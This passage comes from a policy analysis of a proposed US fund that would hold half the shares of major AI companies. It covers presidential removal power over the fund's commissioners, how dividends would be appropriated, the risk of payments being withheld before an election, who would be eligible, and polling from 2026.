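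Courts have not settled whether the president could freely dismiss the members of a body that only manages shares. The justices declined to define the limits of executive power, and DLA Piper expects lower courts to work them out agency by agency (*Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026).

Supporters of the bill can argue that its commission would vote at shareholder meetings, as any investor may, but would not write regulations, judge cases or sue anyone on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court accepted that some offices Congress creates carry no executive power, citing the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of bodies chartered by Congress.

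But unlike the Boy Scouts, this commission would be part of the Treasury, and the president would appoint its leaders. The Court also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The commission would use shares that companies were forced to issue to pursue goals Congress set, even when the other owners objected. A court could reasonably see that as carrying out public policy.

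History may not help the commission either. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts might look for similar bodies from the country's first years. One candidate is the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, a group of senior officials who bought back government debt. But the majority in *Slaughter* concluded that the president could have removed all of them from that work. The First Bank is more like an AI company with a public stake than like the proposed commission, because private shareholders chose the people in charge.

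A fund that held shares passively would probably have a better claim to independence from the president than one that used its votes to change what companies do. This is awkward for the bill's supporters, because a fund that uses its votes needs that independence more.

The board that oversees Puerto Rico's finances faces similar doubts. It also has seven members whom the president may remove only for cause, as the Center for New Economy's *The Supreme Court’s Removal Decisions and What They Mean for Puerto Rico* (2026) notes. A ruling on that board could be an early clue, though the board's powers over a government's finances are quite different from a shareholder's.

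If a court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal, the commission itself would probably survive. In earlier cases the Supreme Court removed the invalid clause and left the rest of the law in force, although it did not decide that question for the FTC. The president could then dismiss commissioners over their votes, and the commission would still hold half the votes in every large AI company. Replacements would have to come from the congressional lists, but a president might challenge the lists too, citing the Court's remark that Congress may not "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work".

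Congress has some ways to limit the damage, and the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists minimum attendance rules and supermajority votes among them. The bill contains neither, so a president might dismiss the critics and leave a few loyal members to decide. If five of the seven members had to agree, four from one party would need the support of at least one other member. But the president could then paralyse the commission by dismissing three members, which would benefit a founder with the largest remaining block of votes.

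The Federal Reserve could hold the shares instead, much as Norway's central bank manages the country's oil fund. But its special status rests on its resemblance to the early banks, and the dissenters in *Slaughter* objected that the majority had not explained how close that resemblance must remain. Holding half the votes in the AI industry might also put the independence of monetary policy at risk.

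An independent auditor would be easier to defend in court because the justices accepted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. An auditor who answered to Congress could inspect the fund's accounts and report on its directors without any power over the companies. A president could still dismiss commissioners, but would find it harder to hide the reason.

### How much to pay out

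The commission would have no say over the size of the payments. The bill only authorizes annual appropriations of up to 5% of the fund's value, minus its running costs. Congress would still have to pass a law to provide the money, and the president could veto it. That law would also divide the money between cash payments and services such as health care and housing.

The Treasury secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would also have some influence by choosing how to value shares that have no market price. If the fund held $1 trillion of such shares, valuing them 10% lower would reduce the maximum payout by $5 billion a year.

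A good reason to require a vote by Congress is that a president who could spend $350 billion a year without one could use the money to reward supporters. President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and Protect Democracy's *Trump's proposed sovereign wealth fund plan, explained* (2025) warned that executive control of such a fund could undermine the legislature's power over spending. But requiring a vote also makes a citizen dividend easy to stop.

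Congress could instead write a formula into law and appropriate the money permanently, as it does for Social Security pensions. Alaska's constitution restricts earmarking revenue, so the state's legislature could not make its dividend automatic, but the federal constitution has no such general rule. A constitutional amendment could protect the formula from later Congresses. The government could also put shares in citizens' own accounts, leaving no central payment to vote on.

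A citizens' assembly could instead propose the size of the dividend, or how to divide the money between cash and services. Organizers choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear evidence before they make a recommendation. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

| Arrangement | Who could stop a payment | Who could make it depend on loyalty | Who could change the rule |
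|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly vote, as in S. 4825 | Either house of Congress, or the president by veto | Congress and the president, through eligibility rules | Congress and the president, every year |
| Formula in ordinary law | Officials who break the law, until a court intervenes | Officials who check eligibility | Congress and the president |
| Formula in the constitution | Officials who break the law, until a court intervenes | Officials who check eligibility, within the amendment's limits | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states |
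| Citizens' own accounts | Company boards, or whoever runs the accounts | The government, mainly for new deposits | Congress for new deposits, but only by confiscation for existing shares |
| Advisory citizens' assembly | Congress or the president, by ignoring its advice | Congress and the president, as with a yearly vote | Congress and the president |

### A president who withholds the money before an election

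Suppose every resident is due to receive $1,000 on 1 October of an election year. The president wants to delay the payment until after the November vote, and hints that it will arrive only if the president's party wins.

A president could block or delay the payment most easily if Congress had to approve it each year. The president can veto the spending bill, and just over a third of either house can sustain the veto. Even if Congress has already provided the money, the president may be able to delay it. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel spending can generally hold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. A hold that began on 1 October would end after a November election. Congress could prevent this delay by requiring payment on a fixed date.

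Under a permanent formula, payments go out unless someone blocks them. To stop them, the president would have to order the Treasury to break the law. Staff might refuse, and recipients could sue, though a court might not rule before the election. A president could also use new fraud checks as a pretext to delay payments in states governed by opponents.

Putting the formula in the constitution would stop a congressional majority that supported the president from repealing the dividend just before the vote, but it would not make the Treasury obey the formula.

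Shares in citizens' own accounts offer better protection if many private firms run the accounts. To stop the payments, the president would then have to coerce all of those firms or persuade the AI companies to postpone their dividends. If the Treasury held every account on one system, a single order could freeze them all. And if the president controlled the public's votes on company boards, the boards could cut off the dividends before any money reached the accounts. It is therefore safer if no one controls both the votes and the payments.

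The Trump administration has not settled on either approach. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours using the shares to fund Trump Accounts, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune. Trump Accounts are investment accounts for children, who generally cannot withdraw the money before they turn 18. A president would have no October payment to withhold under this approach, but it would not help an adult who had just lost a job.

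A citizens' assembly could have recommended the $1,000 in the spring and then disbanded. A president could not threaten its members with dismissal or offer to help them get re-elected. But Congress cannot hand over its power to appropriate money, so it would still have to pass the payment, and the president could veto it. The assembly's recommendation would only make the veto look worse.

An assembly might be more useful for guiding the public's votes in the companies. It could rank the commission's goals and decide, for example, how much profit the public should give up to protect jobs. It would be too slow for urgent board decisions, which the commission would still have to make.

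A president or Congress could also try to make the payments depend on loyalty. Courts would almost certainly reject a law that paid only members of one party. It would be harder to challenge a rule that excluded people convicted of offences common at protests, or that demanded documents some groups struggle to obtain. An equal payment with few conditions leaves the least room for such abuse, though it also sends money to people who do not need it.

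### Who counts as the public

Under the Senate bill, the money would go to "the American people" and towards a decent standard of living for "every man, woman and child in the United States". An American who lives in Paris belongs only to the first group, and a Mexican nurse who works in Texas belongs only to the second. Congress would have to choose between these groups when it set the payment rules.

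Residence is the better test of eligibility if the aim is to help people whose jobs and rents AI affects. Foreign residents also pay taxes and can lose their jobs. Citizenship is easier to defend if the fund is common property, because citizens keep their share when they move abroad and can vote on how the government manages the fund. Some voters might object that payments to residents would attract immigrants, although a waiting period would reduce that incentive.

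Excluding non-citizens would raise everyone else's yearly payment only slightly, from about $1,020 to $1,100 if one resident in 15 were not a citizen. The nurse would lose the whole amount, along with any later increase that turned the dividend into a basic income.

Divided equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, $350 billion a year comes to about $42 each. Most Americans would barely notice such a payment, and it would not be enough to live on even in a poor country.

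A limited share for the poorest would be more practical. If the fund set aside a tenth of its payout, or $35 billion, for the world's poorest 800 million people, each would get about $44. That is slightly more than they would get if the whole payout were divided equally among everyone in the world, and each American would still get about $920 instead of $1,020.

There are good reasons to share some of the gains with people abroad. They wrote some of the material that AI models learned from, and as customers they provide some of the profits. An American system can also replace a call-centre worker in Manila. If frontier AI stays in a few countries, the Philippine government and others may own no AI company and have little AI profit to tax.

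The best argument against sharing the gains with other countries is political. American shareholders would bear much of the cost of the transfer, and American voters would have to keep approving it. A fund that sent large sums abroad might lose voters' support and end up paying nobody. Some of the money could also go to governments that would steal it or use it to stay in power. Other countries can tax the use of AI within their borders, and Congress cannot withdraw that revenue.

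These objections are better reasons to give a modest share and deliver it carefully than to give nothing. The fund could pay people directly where possible, or provide access to AI. At 0.04 cents per question, ten science questions a day for everyone on Earth would cost about $12 billion a year, or 3.5% of the payout. People without electricity or an internet connection would not benefit from AI access, so it could not entirely replace money.

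Foreign recipients also could not vote to defend their payments, so a president who wanted to save money before an election would probably cut theirs first. Giving shares outright to an international fund would protect them better than promising a yearly payment, because Congress could not take the shares back just by not passing a spending bill.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Polls suggest that Americans like the idea of a public fund but are wary of the government as a shareholder. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults between 18 and 29 June. It randomly gave each person one of two versions of a question about legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". One version, which Gizmodo reproduces, attributed the proposal to Sanders, and the other did not name him.

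| Group | Support without Sanders's name | Support with his name |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

In the version without his name, 82% of Democrats and 77% of independents also supported the transfer. These figures are hard to reconcile with 69% overall unless support was much lower among people outside the three groups. The five-point difference between the two versions could be due to chance, since only about half of the sample saw each one. The 11-point drop among Republicans is more likely to be real.

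In a CNBC poll reported in July, 19% of voters said it was appropriate for the federal government to own a portion of companies based in the United States, 49% said it was not and 32% were undecided (Opinion Today, 2026). The fund in Sanders's bill would also belong to the federal government, so the words "owned by the American public" probably made the idea more attractive. The polls are not directly comparable, because CNBC asked about companies in general, at a time when the Trump administration was buying stakes in many of them.

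Fewer people choose a dividend when they see it among other policies. In July, Verasight asked 1,000 adults which of seven ideas about AI they would want state or federal policymakers to adopt, and let them pick as many as they liked. The most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

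Supervision has much broader support. In Verasight's June survey, 89% of respondents wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models, and 81% thought the government should be able to block a dangerous one. In a RAND survey of 2,000 adults, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle also found very strong support for monitoring AI.

Support for transferring shares does not mean that people trust the government to run AI companies. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. The question about transferring shares did not mention the commission, its votes or the president's power over its members, and some supporters might change their minds if it did.
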